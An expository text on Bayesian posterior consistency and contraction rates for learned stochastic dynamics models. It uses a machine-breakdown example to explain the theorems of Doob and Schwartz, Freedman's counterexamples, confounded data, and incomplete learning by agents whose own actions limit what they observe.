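# Posterior consistency and contraction rates for Bayesian learning of stochastic dynamics models

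## What it means for a learned dynamics model to converge

A stochastic dynamics model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action taken. Such models are used for problems such as machine wear, queues and robots that slip, and their probabilities usually have to be learned from data. The Bayesian approach starts with a probability distribution over candidate models and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. The updated distribution is called the posterior. Posterior consistency means that the posterior concentrates on the true model as data accumulate, and a contraction rate measures how quickly it does so.

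Much of the theory was developed for data that a learner can obtain without acting. When a learner acts, its choices determine which data it sees. Dimitrakakis and Ortner (2023), in the textbook *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a commuter who always takes the same route to work, and so learns how long that route takes on different days but nothing about other routes.

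### Bayes' rule for a trajectory

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the next state s' follows with probability p(s'|s,a). The transition model p depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action based on the whole history so far, so it can describe an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns.

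Most of what follows uses the example of a machine that is either working or broken. At each step while it works, the agent runs it slow or fast. A slow step breaks it with probability 0.10 and a fast step with probability 0.30. A broken machine returns to service with probability 0.5 per step. The agent knows this repair probability but must learn the pair of breakdown probabilities, (0.10, 0.30).

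The agent starts with a prior, a distribution over candidate pairs. A candidate's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the data, and the posterior is the distribution after the agent observes the data. Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in their lecture notes *Bayesian Statistics*, recommend remembering Bayes' formula as a reweighting rule that multiplies each candidate's prior weight by its likelihood, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

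For an agent, the data are a trajectory of states and actions. Write hₜ for the history up to step t. Given the starting state, the probability of the trajectory under a candidate p is

π(a₀|h₀) p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|h₁) p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × … × π(aₙ₋₁|hₙ₋₁) p(sₙ|sₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁).

Half of these factors concern the agent and not the world. They are the same numbers whichever candidate p is under consideration, so they multiply the top and the bottom of Bayes' formula equally and cancel. What remains is

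posterior weight of p ∝ prior weight of p × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × … × p(sₙ|sₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁).

*Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) goes through the same algebra line by line for a related posterior. Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning*, states that if the prior does not depend on the policy, the posterior given a history is the same for every policy that could have produced that history. The agent can consult its own posterior before each action, since that posterior is a function of the history. So an engineer who starts from the agent's prior and reads the machine's log should end up with exactly the agent's posterior.

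In practice the rule is often applied one transition at a time. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) trains several neural networks as rival dynamics models, gives each the same initial probability, and multiplies each probability by the likelihood that network assigned to the observed transition and reward. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes a simpler version for finitely many states. It keeps a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors, for every state-action pair and adds observed transition counts to the prior's parameters. For the machine, a uniform prior amounts to one imaginary breakage and one imaginary safe step at each speed. After 125 slow steps with 12 breakages, the slow-speed counts are 13 breakages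 and 114 safe steps, so the estimated chance of breaking is 0.102, while the fast-speed counts are still 1 and 1.

### When the cancellation fails

The action probabilities drop out only if the actions depended on nothing beyond the recorded history. Statisticians call this kind of condition sequential ignorability, and *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) notes that work on learning from other agents' data almost always assumes it. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, give medical records as a case where it fails. A doctor chooses a treatment partly on early warning signs or clinical intuition that are not recorded. The records then mix the effect of the treatment with the doctor's reasons for choosing it, so ordinary model learning from them is inconsistent.

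Suppose the machine has a bearing that runs hot on a random half of the steps. The chance of breaking is 0.15 at slow speed and 0.45 at fast speed on hot steps, and 0.05 and 0.15 on cool steps, so the averages are still 0.10 and 0.30. An operator who can feel the heat runs slow on hot steps and fast on cool ones, but the log lists only speeds and breakages. In that log, 15% of slow steps and 15% of fast steps end in a breakage. A Bayesian who applies the formula above to the log will become increasingly certain that speed makes no difference.

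More of the same data would not help. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that different environments can generate identical observational records, but that a single informative intervention on the action identifies the true one. Here, setting the speed by coin flip would be enough. An agent that learns from its own actions avoids the problem in the operator's data, because it cannot act on a signal it never receives.

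### How quickly evidence accumulates

The posterior odds between two candidates move by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to each observation. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio when the observations come from the true distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For slow running, with the true value 0.10 against a rival value of 0.20, it comes to

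0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.80) ≈ 0.037 nats per visit,

where a visit is a step on which the working machine runs slow. Each breakage doubles the odds in favour of the rival, and each safe step multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 9/8. Over ten typical visits, nine safe and one not, the truth gains by a factor of about 1.44. An agent that starts at even odds needs ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats to reach 100 to 1, which takes about 125 visits. A machine that always runs slow is in working order five-sixths of the time, so that is about 150 steps.

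The figure is an average, and individual runs vary widely. In 125 visits we expect 12 or 13 breakages, but about one run in eight will have 17 or more, and at 17 the odds are only about 2.5 to 1.

KL divergence is not a distance. Swapping the roles of 0.10 and 0.20 gives 0.044 instead of 0.037. It can also be infinite, when the rival rules out something that in fact happens: a candidate on which the machine never breaks is dead after one breakage. For measuring how far apart two models are, statisticians therefore often use the Hellinger distance, which is symmetric and bounded. One takes the square roots of the probabilities, sums the squared differences, and takes the square root of the total. For 0.10 against 0.20,

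h² = (√0.10 − √0.20)² + (√0.90 − √0.80)² ≈ 0.020,

so h is about 0.14 on a scale that ends at √2. The squared Hellinger distance never exceeds the KL divergence, as Szabó and van der Vaart prove in a few lines, so two models that are far apart in Hellinger distance are also ones that data can separate at a decent speed.

### What an agent cannot learn from its own data

With several states and actions, the expected evidence against a rival model is the sum, over state-action pairs, of the expected number of visits to each pair times the KL divergence there. *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Gopalan and Mannor, 2015) averages the divergences over states, weighting each state by how often a fixed policy visits it in the long run. Data from the policy can distinguish two models if this policy-weighted KL divergence is positive.

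If an agent always runs the machine slow, its policy-weighted divergence against the rival pair (0.20, 0.30) is five-sixths of 0.037, or about 0.031 nats per step. Against the rival pair (0.10, 0.90), the divergence is zero. This second rival and the true model assign the same probability to every history the agent can produce, so the odds between them still equal the prior odds after a million steps. Bayes' rule is applied correctly throughout, and its formula is the same for passive and chosen data, but the limit of the posterior need not be the same.

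How much this matters depends on the prior. The agent running the machine treats the two speeds as separate unknowns, so it learns nothing about fast running from slow running. Gopalan and Mannor describe a queue with known FAST and SLOW service rates, where only the packet arrival rate is unknown, so every transition gives information about it whichever service the agent chooses. Likewise, an agent that knew fast running triples the risk could learn both risks from slow running alone, but that knowledge would have to come from somewhere other than the data.

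Convergence is harder to establish when the agent sees only noisy readings of the state. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The policy's factors in the likelihood still don't affect comparisons between models, but a candidate can nearly match the true model's likelihood and still have the wrong transition probabilities. To rule this out, the paper imposes several conditions on the model and requires the policy to choose every action with at least some minimum probability after every reading. One of its key bounds is proportional to the inverse of that minimum, so it is useless if the agent never takes one of its actions, such as running fast.

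### Four claims that go by the name of convergence

When someone reports that a learned dynamics model "converges", they may mean any of the following.

- The posterior is consistent: for every distance ε, however small, the posterior probability of models farther than ε from the truth tends to zero.
- The posterior contracts at a rate εₙ: the probability of models farther than Mₙεₙ from the truth tends to zero for every sequence Mₙ that grows without limit, however slowly.
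- Predictions become accurate on-path, that is, in the situations to which the agent's own behaviour leads.
- The agent acts well, earning close to what the best policy for the true dynamics would earn.

Doob (1949) and Schwartz (1965) gave the classical conditions for posterior consistency. The explanatory post *Schwartz's Theorem and weak posterior consistency* points out that people with different priors need consistency to end up agreeing. For example, if two agents always run slow, and one is convinced that running fast is safe while the other is convinced that it is ruinous, they can share their observations forever without getting closer to agreement about running fast.

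Consistency doesn't limit how long the posterior takes to concentrate. An agent that runs fast only on working steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on will run fast infinitely often, so its posterior concentrates on the true pair. But its first million working steps include only 20 fast runs, and distinguishing 0.30 from 0.20 at odds of 100 to 1 takes about 164. The 164th comes at around working step 10⁴⁹.

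Accurate predictions along the agent's trajectory are much easier to get than identifying the true parameter. The agent predicts the next state by averaging its candidates' predictions, weighted by the posterior. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) proves under one condition that this average converges to the true transition probabilities along the trajectory, but needs two more to prove that the posterior concentrates on the true parameter. The first result holds because the logarithm of the true model's posterior probability rises at each step, on average, by the KL divergence between the true transition probabilities and the agent's prediction. That logarithm can't exceed zero, so the total of these divergences is finite. If the prior gives the true model a probability of 1/100, the expected total is at most 4.6 nats over the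 agent's lifetime, whatever it does. The bound doesn't constrain the agent's beliefs about a speed it never tries.

*Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning* (2026) proves posterior consistency for data from a Markov chain and uses it to show that the agent's estimates of long-run value also converge. But an agent may need to know rather little about the dynamics to choose correctly. Suppose a working step earns 1 at slow speed and 2 at fast speed, and a broken machine earns nothing. Always running slow earns 0.83 per step on average. Always running fast earns 1.25 at the true breakage chance of 0.30, and it remains the better choice as long as that chance is below 0.70. About 14 fast runs are enough to favour 0.30 over 0.70 at 100 to 1, compared with the 164 needed to rule out 0.20. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision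 Processes* (2026) studies the easier problem of identifying the best policy, and proves a limit on how fast the posterior probability that some other policy is best can shrink, however the agent explores.

An agent that starts out nearly sure that the chance of breaking at fast speed is 0.90, and always takes the action that looks best on its current estimate, will run slow at every step. Economists call this incomplete learning. The agent's on-path predictions become arbitrarily accurate, and its behavior is optimal if the true chance is 0.90 or 0.75. If the true chance is 0.30, its regret, the reward it loses relative to the best policy, is 0.42 per step, a third of the best policy's reward. The agent can't detect this loss from its data, which look the same in either case because it never runs fast.

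## 1949 to 1965: the theorems of Doob and Schwartz

The classical theorems concern independent draws from one unknown distribution, with no actions. A machine that always runs slow produces such data, since each working step ends in a breakage with probability 0.10 whatever happened before. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008) traces the first consistency result to Laplace. In 1949 Joseph Doob proved a consistency theorem that covers nearly any set of candidate models.

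### Doob's theorem

Doob gave only an outline of the proof. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, supplies the rest. Label each candidate by θ, write P_θ for the distribution it gives to one observation, and write Π for the prior. The theorem has three conditions:

- The observations and the labels belong to Borel subsets of complete separable metric spaces. Finite sets, countable sets and vectors of real numbers all qualify.
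- For every event A, the probability P_θ(A) is a measurable function of θ, so that one can average it over the prior.
- Different labels give different distributions. Statisticians call this identifiability.

Then the posterior is consistent on a set of labels with prior probability one. If the true label θ₀ belongs to that set, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ₀ tends to one for almost every sequence of data. The theorem puts no limit on the number of candidates and doesn't require them to vary smoothly.

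The proof treats θ as a draw from the prior and the data as a draw from P_θ. For any set B of candidates, the agent's expectation of B's posterior probability after the next observation equals its current value. For example, an agent that gives even odds to breakage chances of 0.10 and 0.20 expects a breakage with probability 0.15. A breakage would lower its probability for 0.10 to 1/3 and a safe step would raise it to 9/17, so the expected value is 0.15 × 1/3 + 0.85 × 9/17 = 1/2, the same as before. The posterior probability of B is therefore a martingale, and because it stays between 0 and 1, it converges with probability 1. Its limit is the probability of B given the whole infinite sequence of data.

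That infinite sequence determines θ. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of each event converges to its true probability. These probabilities determine P_θ, which determines θ because the model is identifiable. So the limit is 1 if θ is in B and 0 if it is not. Most of Miller's proof is spent showing that the rule for recovering θ from the data is measurable.

All this holds with probability one under the joint draw of θ and the data. The joint probability of failure is the prior-weighted average of the probability of failure when θ is true. Since this average is zero, the probability of failure is zero for every θ outside a set of prior probability zero. Repeating the argument for a countable collection of sets B, from which every neighbourhood can be built, completes the proof.

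The martingale step doesn't need independent data. Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, extended the theorem to other sequences of observations, provided some function of the whole sequence recovers θ. An agent can break this condition through its own behaviour, for example by never running the machine fast. Its beliefs then still converge, but not necessarily to the truth.

### The exceptional set

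Doob's theorem gives no assurance about true models in the set of prior probability zero that it excludes. The notes *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008) say that the Bayesian is "subjectively certain" of converging on the truth, but call this "not as reassuring as one might wish". Critics of the theorem have raised the extreme case of a prior that puts all its weight on a single model. The theorem still holds, but the posterior is wrong whenever any other model is true.

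Miller replies that a badly chosen prior causes this. With finitely many real parameters, a prior whose density is positive everywhere leaves an exceptional set of zero volume. But he concedes that one still can't tell whether a given true parameter value belongs to it. If the agent has a uniform prior on the slow-speed breakage chance, Doob's theorem guarantees consistency for all values except a set of total length zero, but does not determine whether 0.10 is in that set. Such a set can also have as many points as the real line, as in an example Schwartz gives.

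Doob's theorem guarantees consistency for every candidate when the candidates form a finite or infinite list and each has positive prior probability, because only the empty set then has prior probability zero. Suppose a candidate has prior probability 1/1000, and the posterior fails to converge to the truth with probability δ when that candidate is true. The overall probability of failure is then at least δ/1000. Doob's argument shows that this overall probability is zero, so δ must be zero.

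The lecture notes *Frontiers of Statistics* (Bhattacharya and Pati, 2019) show that the law of large numbers is enough to prove consistency for a finite list of candidates. The log odds of a wrong candidate against the true one, divided by the number of observations, tend to minus the KL divergence between them, so the odds go to zero. This argument requires a grain of truth, meaning that the list must contain the true model exactly. A uniform prior on the breakage chance doesn't meet this requirement, because it gives the single value 0.10 probability zero.

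### Freedman's counterexample

A natural weaker requirement is that the truth lies in the support of the prior, meaning that the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, proved that if an observation has finitely many possible values, the posterior is consistent at exactly the truths in the support. The posterior under the uniform prior is therefore consistent at 0.10, because the prior's support includes that value.

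The result is false when there are infinitely many possible values. Freedman proved that for any true distribution that gives positive probability to infinitely many values, and any wrong distribution, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth but whose posterior converges to the wrong distribution for almost every data sequence. He explains that the data at any stage concern only finitely many values, while the agent has to draw conclusions about all of them. If the prior has "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails", he writes, disaster follows.

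Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, outlines a construction in which the prior spreads its weight over two sequences of models, one approaching the truth and the other approaching a wrong distribution. The prior weights on the models near the truth shrink so fast that the posterior always concentrates on the other sequence.

A simpler construction, which Freedman used in a 1965 paper, produces the same effect in the machine's repairs. It uses candidate models that each rule out one possible value. A broken machine returns to service with probability 0.5 per step, so a repair takes m steps with probability 1/2ᵐ. Suppose the agent doesn't know this. Its prior gives probability 1/2 to a wrong model Q, in which the chance of repair is 0.25 per step and the average repair takes four steps instead of two. The prior divides the other half among models P₁, P₂, P₃ and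 so on, with the weight on Pₘ proportional to exp(−4ᵐ). Model Pₘ matches the truth except that it rules out repairs of exactly m steps and rescales the other probabilities to sum to one.

This prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Between Pₘ and the truth this distance is 1/2ᵐ, so every neighbourhood contains Pₘ for all large m.

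But the first m-step repair rules out Pₘ. P₃, for example, starts with odds of about e⁻⁶⁰ relative to Q. Until a three-step repair occurs, the data favour P₃ over Q by about 0.48 nats per repair, so P₃ needs about 125 repairs to catch up. One repair in eight takes three steps, so P₃ is almost certainly ruled out long before that. For larger m, the initial handicap grows like 4ᵐ and the expected wait for an m-step repair only like 2ᵐ, so catching up is even less likely. The posterior probability of Q therefore tends to one, and with unlimited data the agent becomes certain that repairs take twice as long as they really do.

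Some statisticians objected to Freedman's example because building its prior required knowing the truth. Freedman answered them in a 1965 paper by showing that, among all pairs of a truth and a prior on a countable set of outcomes, those for which the posterior is consistent form a meagre set, which is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Kleijn thinks the only justified conclusion is that a condition on the prior is missing. Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart (2000) suggest in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* that such examples may overemphasize cases where Bayesian estimation fails.

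*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) argues against treating the failures as purely contrived, and describes an example that Ferguson and colleagues published in 1992. The prior gives probability 1/2 to a continuous distribution H and 1/2 to a Dirichlet process (a standard prior over unknown distributions) centred on H. Every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, so it makes repeated values likely, but continuous measurements never repeat. With the process's concentration parameter set to 1, the odds in favour of H after n distinct measurements are n!, or about 3.6 million to one after ten. These odds are the same whatever continuous distribution on the same range produced the measurements, so the agent becomes certain of H even if H is badly wrong.

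A modeller could choose such a prior without expecting a problem, by putting half the weight on a favourite simple model and half on a flexible alternative. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, found the same pattern on the integers with tail-free priors. For repair times, a simple prior of this kind draws an independent chance of finishing at each step, given that the repair has lasted that long. A tail-free prior leads to a consistent posterior, but mixing it with a point mass can make the posterior inconsistent.

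### Schwartz's theorem

Lorraine Schwartz, who died while her paper was in press, found the missing condition. Her theorem concerns one fixed truth, so it has no exceptional set. Let the observations be independent draws from a distribution with density p₀, and let U be a neighbourhood of p₀. Write K(p₀, p) for the KL divergence of a candidate p from the truth. The theorem has two conditions:

- **KL support.** For every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the candidates with K(p₀, p) < ε.
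- **Tests.** There are functions φₙ of the first n observations, with values between 0 and 1, such that the expected value of φₙ tends to 0 under p₀, and the expected value of 1 − φₙ tends to 0 uniformly over all candidates outside U.

Then the posterior probability of the models outside U tends to zero for almost every data sequence. One can read φₙ as the probability that a statistician rejects the truth after seeing n observations. The testing condition requires that the statistician rarely rejects the truth when it generated the data, and rarely fails to reject it when a model outside U did.

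The slow-running machine satisfies both conditions under a uniform prior. Breakage chances between 0.09 and 0.11 have prior probability 0.02, and all lie within 0.0006 nats of the true 0.10. A smaller ε gives a smaller interval, which still has positive probability. For the tests, let U be the interval from 0.05 to 0.15. Each test rejects 0.10 when the observed frequency of breakages differs from it by more than 0.025. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, puts each error probability below 2·exp(−n/800), which is less than 0.4% after 5,000 observations.

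The proof needs these errors to shrink exponentially, and Schwartz showed that this requires no further assumption. If tests satisfy the condition, there is a block length k at which both errors are below 1/8. We can split the data into m blocks of k observations, apply the test to each block, and reject the truth if the average of the m results exceeds 1/4. That average has expectation below 1/8 under the truth and above 7/8 under any model outside U. The blocks are independent, so by Hoeffding's inequality both errors of the combined test are at most exp(−m/32).

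### The proof

Write Rₙ(p) for the likelihood ratio of p to the truth, the product of p(Xᵢ)/p₀(Xᵢ) over the first n observations. Bayes' formula becomes

posterior probability outside U = Nₙ/Dₙ,

where Nₙ is the integral of Rₙ(p) over the candidates outside U, weighted by the prior, and Dₙ is the same integral over all candidates. Let both test errors be at most exp(−cn). Since the posterior probability never exceeds 1, it is at most φₙ + (1 − φₙ)Nₙ/Dₙ.

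*The tests bound the numerator.* The expectation of φₙ under the truth is at most exp(−cn). These bounds have a finite sum over n, so φₙ tends to zero for almost every data sequence, by Markov's inequality and the Borel–Cantelli lemma. Multiplying by Rₙ(p) turns an expectation under p₀ into an expectation under p, because the true density cancels. The expectation of (1 − φₙ)Nₙ under the truth is therefore the integral, over the candidates p outside U, of the expectation of 1 − φₙ under p. This integral is at most exp(−cn), so the same two results give (1 − φₙ)Nₙ ≤ exp(−cn/2) for all large n, for almost every data sequence.

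*The prior mass near the truth bounds the denominator from below.* Fix ε > 0 and keep only the candidates with K(p₀, p) < ε. For each of them, the average of the n log-ratios tends to −K(p₀, p) > −ε by the law of large numbers, so exp(2εn)·Rₙ(p) tends to infinity. These candidates have positive total weight by KL support, so Fatou's lemma implies that the integral of exp(2εn)·Rₙ(p) over them also tends to infinity. Hence Dₙ ≥ exp(−2εn) for all large n.

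Choose ε = c/8. The ratio is then at most exp(−cn/2 + cn/4) = exp(−cn/4), which goes to zero.

Schwartz's proof uses independence for the law of large numbers in the denominator and to combine blocks of data into exponentially powerful tests. The cancellation in the numerator holds for any data with a joint density. Schwartz pointed this out and noted that laws of large numbers also exist for certain Markov processes, so similar results should follow there. Miller (2019), in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*, proves a theorem with the same structure without assuming a probability model. It requires the average log-likelihood of each candidate to converge, and to stay below the limit for the best candidate everywhere outside a neighbourhood of that candidate.

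When an agent acts, the policy's factors also cancel from Rₙ(p), so the numerator argument still holds. But the tests may not exist, since no test can separate two models that differ only at a speed the agent never uses.

### Why KL support is stronger than ordinary support

The prior on repair times violates Schwartz's first condition even though it gives positive probability to every total variation neighbourhood of the truth. Each model Pₘ gives probability zero to an m-step repair, which has positive probability under the truth, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite, however close the two are in total variation. The only other candidate, Q, is 0.288 nats from the truth, so the prior gives probability zero to the set of models within, say, 0.1 nats.

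The posterior becomes consistent if each Pₘ gives an m-step repair half its true probability instead of none, with the same rescaling and prior weights as before. The divergence of Pₘ is then about 0.19/2ᵐ nats, which tends to zero, so the truth is in the KL support. Convergence is still very slow: P₁ soon overtakes Q, but P₂ overtakes P₁ only after about 630 repairs, and P₃ overtakes P₂ after about 2,700. The original inconsistency therefore came from the zero probability in each Pₘ, and the small weights exp(−4ᵐ) only delay convergence.

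With finitely many next states, the distinction disappears. Any model close enough to the truth then gives positive probability to everything that can happen, so its KL divergence is small too. The danger for a finite transition model is a prior that excludes a possible transition. Kleijn and Zhao (2017), in *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate*, describe a statistician who is sure that all errors in a regression are positive when a few are negative. Eventually the data include an observation that every candidate model rules out, and Bayes' formula divides zero by zero. An agent certain that a slow machine never breaks would have the same problem the first time one broke.

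### Weak and strong neighbourhoods

Schwartz's theorem holds for any neighbourhood that has the required tests, so the choice of neighbourhood matters. A weak neighbourhood of p₀ contains the distributions that nearly match it on finitely many averages of bounded continuous functions. A strong neighbourhood contains those within a small total variation or Hellinger distance of p₀, which requires a near match on every event at once. For example, suppose a robot's slip on each step is uniform between 0 and 1 metre, and a rival model has a density that alternates between 2 and 0 on successive millimetres. Any function that changes little over a millimetre has nearly the same average under both models. But the slips that have probability zero under the rival model have total probability 1/2 under the uniform one.

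Tests for weak neighbourhoods always exist. For each of the finitely many functions, the test compares its average in the data with its expectation under the truth, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the errors as it did for the breakage frequency. So KL support alone gives weak consistency. Kleijn notes that the agent's predicted average of any bounded continuous function then converges to the true one.

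For strong neighbourhoods, the tests may not exist. *Schwartz's Theorem and weak posterior consistency* reports results by Le Cam and Barron showing this for the full set of densities. Alternative densities can oscillate on ever finer scales, and no single test detects all of them after n observations. Kleijn and Zhao state a version of the theorem for Hellinger neighbourhoods, which assumes that finitely many Hellinger balls of any given radius cover the whole model. Later work relaxed this assumption with sieves and entropy conditions. On a countable set of states, weak and strong neighbourhoods coincide, so KL support is enough for consistency in both senses.

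### Consistency without KL support

KL support is sufficient but not necessary, as an example in Schwartz's paper shows. The true distribution is uniform on [0, 1], the case θ = 0. For θ > 0, the density is close to uniform except for a deep dip of width about 2θ near zero. As θ shrinks, the density approaches the truth in total variation, but the dip deepens and the KL divergence grows, reaching about 4.6 nats at θ = 0.01. No candidate except the truth is close to it in KL divergence.

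With a uniform prior on θ the posterior is nevertheless consistent at θ = 0, but with a prior density proportional to exp(−1/θ) it is not. After n observations, the candidates that still fit about as well as the truth are those with θ below roughly 1/n, because probably no observation has fallen into their dips. The uniform prior gives these candidates a probability of order 1/n, whereas the other prior makes their probability exponentially small, so the posterior favors larger θ. Schwartz proved a separate theorem for such cases, which uses total variation balls whose radius shrinks faster than 1/n and requires that their prior probability not fall exponentially.

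Kleijn and Zhao give a simpler case in which no prior can satisfy Schwartz's condition. Suppose a measurement always falls in an interval of width 1 whose location is unknown. Two candidate densities with different locations each give zero probability to some values that the other allows, so their KL divergence is infinite. The location is still easy to learn. If the density is uniform, 100 measurements typically narrow the location to an interval about 0.02 wide. Kleijn and Zhao prove a theorem that replaces the KL neighbourhoods with other sets of positive prior probability, but requires stricter conditions on the model, such as finite expected likelihood ratios.

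The denominator step shows that the prior-weighted average of candidates near the truth gives the data a density at most an exponential factor lower than the truth does. So any event that is sufficiently rare under that average must also become rare under the truth. Kleijn uses this property to define a weaker condition, remote contiguity. A sequence of true distributions is remotely contiguous to a sequence of averages at rate ρₙ if every event whose probability under the averages shrinks faster than ρₙ has a probability under the truth that tends to zero. The definition doesn't require independence, so it also applies to dependent data, and it allows priors that change with the sample size.

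Kleijn uses remote contiguity to connect the theorems of Doob and Schwartz. He proves that the posterior separates two sets of models, for almost every truth under the prior, exactly when there are tests whose errors vanish on average over the prior. For independent data such tests nearly always exist, which gives another proof of Doob's theorem. Remote contiguity then extends the conclusion from almost every truth to a particular one, provided the test errors shrink fast enough relative to the prior mass near it. Kleijn also checks where remote contiguity fails in Freedman's examples, using a prior with finitely many candidates near the truth, each of which rules out some possible value. The probability that all the excluded values have appeared is zero under every average of these candidates but tends to one under the truth.

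## 1974 to 1989: agents whose own choices limit what they learn

The theorems of Doob and Schwartz assume that the learner's choices don't affect the data. In the 1970s control theorists and economists separately asked whether an agent that learns from the results of its own actions still learns the true model. Both groups found cases where it doesn't, even when the true model is among the candidates and the agent has unlimited time.

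### Acting on the current best estimate

Control theorists studied certainty equivalence, in which the agent estimates the model at each step and then acts as if the estimate were exact. Mandl's *Estimation and control in Markov chains* (1974) analysed this rule for a process with finitely many states and an unknown parameter. His identifiability condition requires that any two parameter values give different transition probabilities in at least one state, whatever action the agent takes there. If the process keeps returning to every state, evidence against a wrong value accumulates however the agent behaves. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recounts that, under this condition, the maximum likelihood estimates converge to the true transition probabilities and the agent achieves the best possible long-run average reward.

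The agent running the machine meets the condition if it knows that fast running triples the risk of breaking, because any two of its candidate pairs of risks then differ at both speeds. If the two risks are separate unknowns, the condition fails, because (0.10, 0.30) and (0.10, 0.90) give the same risk for slow running.

Many problems have separate unknowns. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) calls the condition highly restrictive because it fails even for a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. Doshi and Shreve slightly weakened the original condition, but according to *Learning to Detect an Odd Restless Markov Arm with a Trembling Hand* (2021), it is unclear whether either version is enough when there are infinitely many states.

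Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, showed what the agent still learns without the condition. With finitely many candidates, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to a candidate that gives the true transition probabilities under the policy the agent adopts for that candidate, though it may be wrong about every other policy. Control theorists call this closed-loop identification.

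The machine example shows how easily this goes wrong. Suppose the only candidates are the truth, (0.10, 0.30), and a rival, (0.10, 0.90), and the agent's first estimate is the truth. As before, a working step earns 1 at slow speed and 2 at fast speed, so the agent runs the machine fast. With probability 0.30 the machine breaks on that first step. A break is three times as likely under the rival, so the estimate switches to the rival, for which slow running is best. Both candidates give the same probability of a break at slow speed, so the likelihood ratio stays at 3 from then on. Counting later runs of bad luck, the agent gets stuck in this way about 37% of the time, and loses about a third of the reward it could have had.

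Since the limiting candidate is correct about the policy the agent follows, the reward it predicts for that policy is the reward the agent gets, which can't exceed the best reward available under the truth. So an agent can settle on a model that is too pessimistic about the best reward, but not on one that is too optimistic, because acting on that model would reveal the error. Borkar and Varaiya's result thus suggested a correction that favours candidates with high optimal rewards, one of several remedies that rely on exploration.

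### Easley and Kiefer: beliefs converge, but not always to the truth

A certainty-equivalent agent ignores what its actions would teach it. Economists studied agents that plan over an infinite future, discount later rewards and are willing to give up some immediate reward for information. In 1974 Michael Rothschild considered a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing the demand at each. He showed that even under the optimal policy, the seller can, with positive probability, fail to identify the best price. Keskin and Zeevi (2017) credit him with the term "incomplete learning" in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*.

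Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, generalized the question. They proved that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but that in some problems the optimal strategy leads to a limit that is not concentrated on the true parameter. Battigalli and Lanzani (2016), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, give a readable proof for finitely many actions, outcomes and candidate models. They assume that the prior gives the true model positive probability, that the optimal strategy is unique, and that only one action has the highest immediate reward under the limiting belief.

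The proof starts like Doob's. Whatever actions the agent picks, the posterior probability of each candidate model is a martingale, so it converges. Because the prior gives the true model positive probability, the posterior probability also converges with probability one when the true model generates the data.

The agent's beliefs must converge to one that its recurring actions no longer change. Bayes' rule leaves a belief unchanged after every possible outcome only if all candidates with positive weight give those outcomes the same probabilities. So for any action the agent takes infinitely often, every surviving candidate gives the results the same probabilities as the true model. Doob's argument then shows that only the true model survives, provided the agent's actions distinguish the candidates.

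An action that can't change the agent's belief has no value as an experiment, so an optimal agent would repeat it forever only if it had the highest immediate expected reward under that belief. Otherwise, the agent would expect to do better by switching permanently to an action with a higher expected reward. Game theorists call the end state a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the action is best given the belief and its results never contradict the belief.

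### Why stopping can be optimal

Battigalli and Lanzani illustrate the theorem with two options. The safe one always pays 2. The risky one pays 3 or 0, and the agent considers two models of it. Either the two payoffs are equally likely, so that the average is 1.5, or 3 has probability 5/6 and the average is 2.5. Under the optimal policy, the agent takes the risky option while its probability for the equal-chances model is below a threshold, and the safe option once it is above. The safe option gives no information about the risky one, so an agent that switches to it never switches back.

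The threshold depends on how patient the agent is. An agent with discount factor β weights a reward t steps away by βᵗ. With β = 0, it cares only about the next payoff, and its threshold is 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.75 at β = 0.9 and about 0.95 at β = 0.99. A more patient agent experiments more, but it still stops after a long enough run of bad results.

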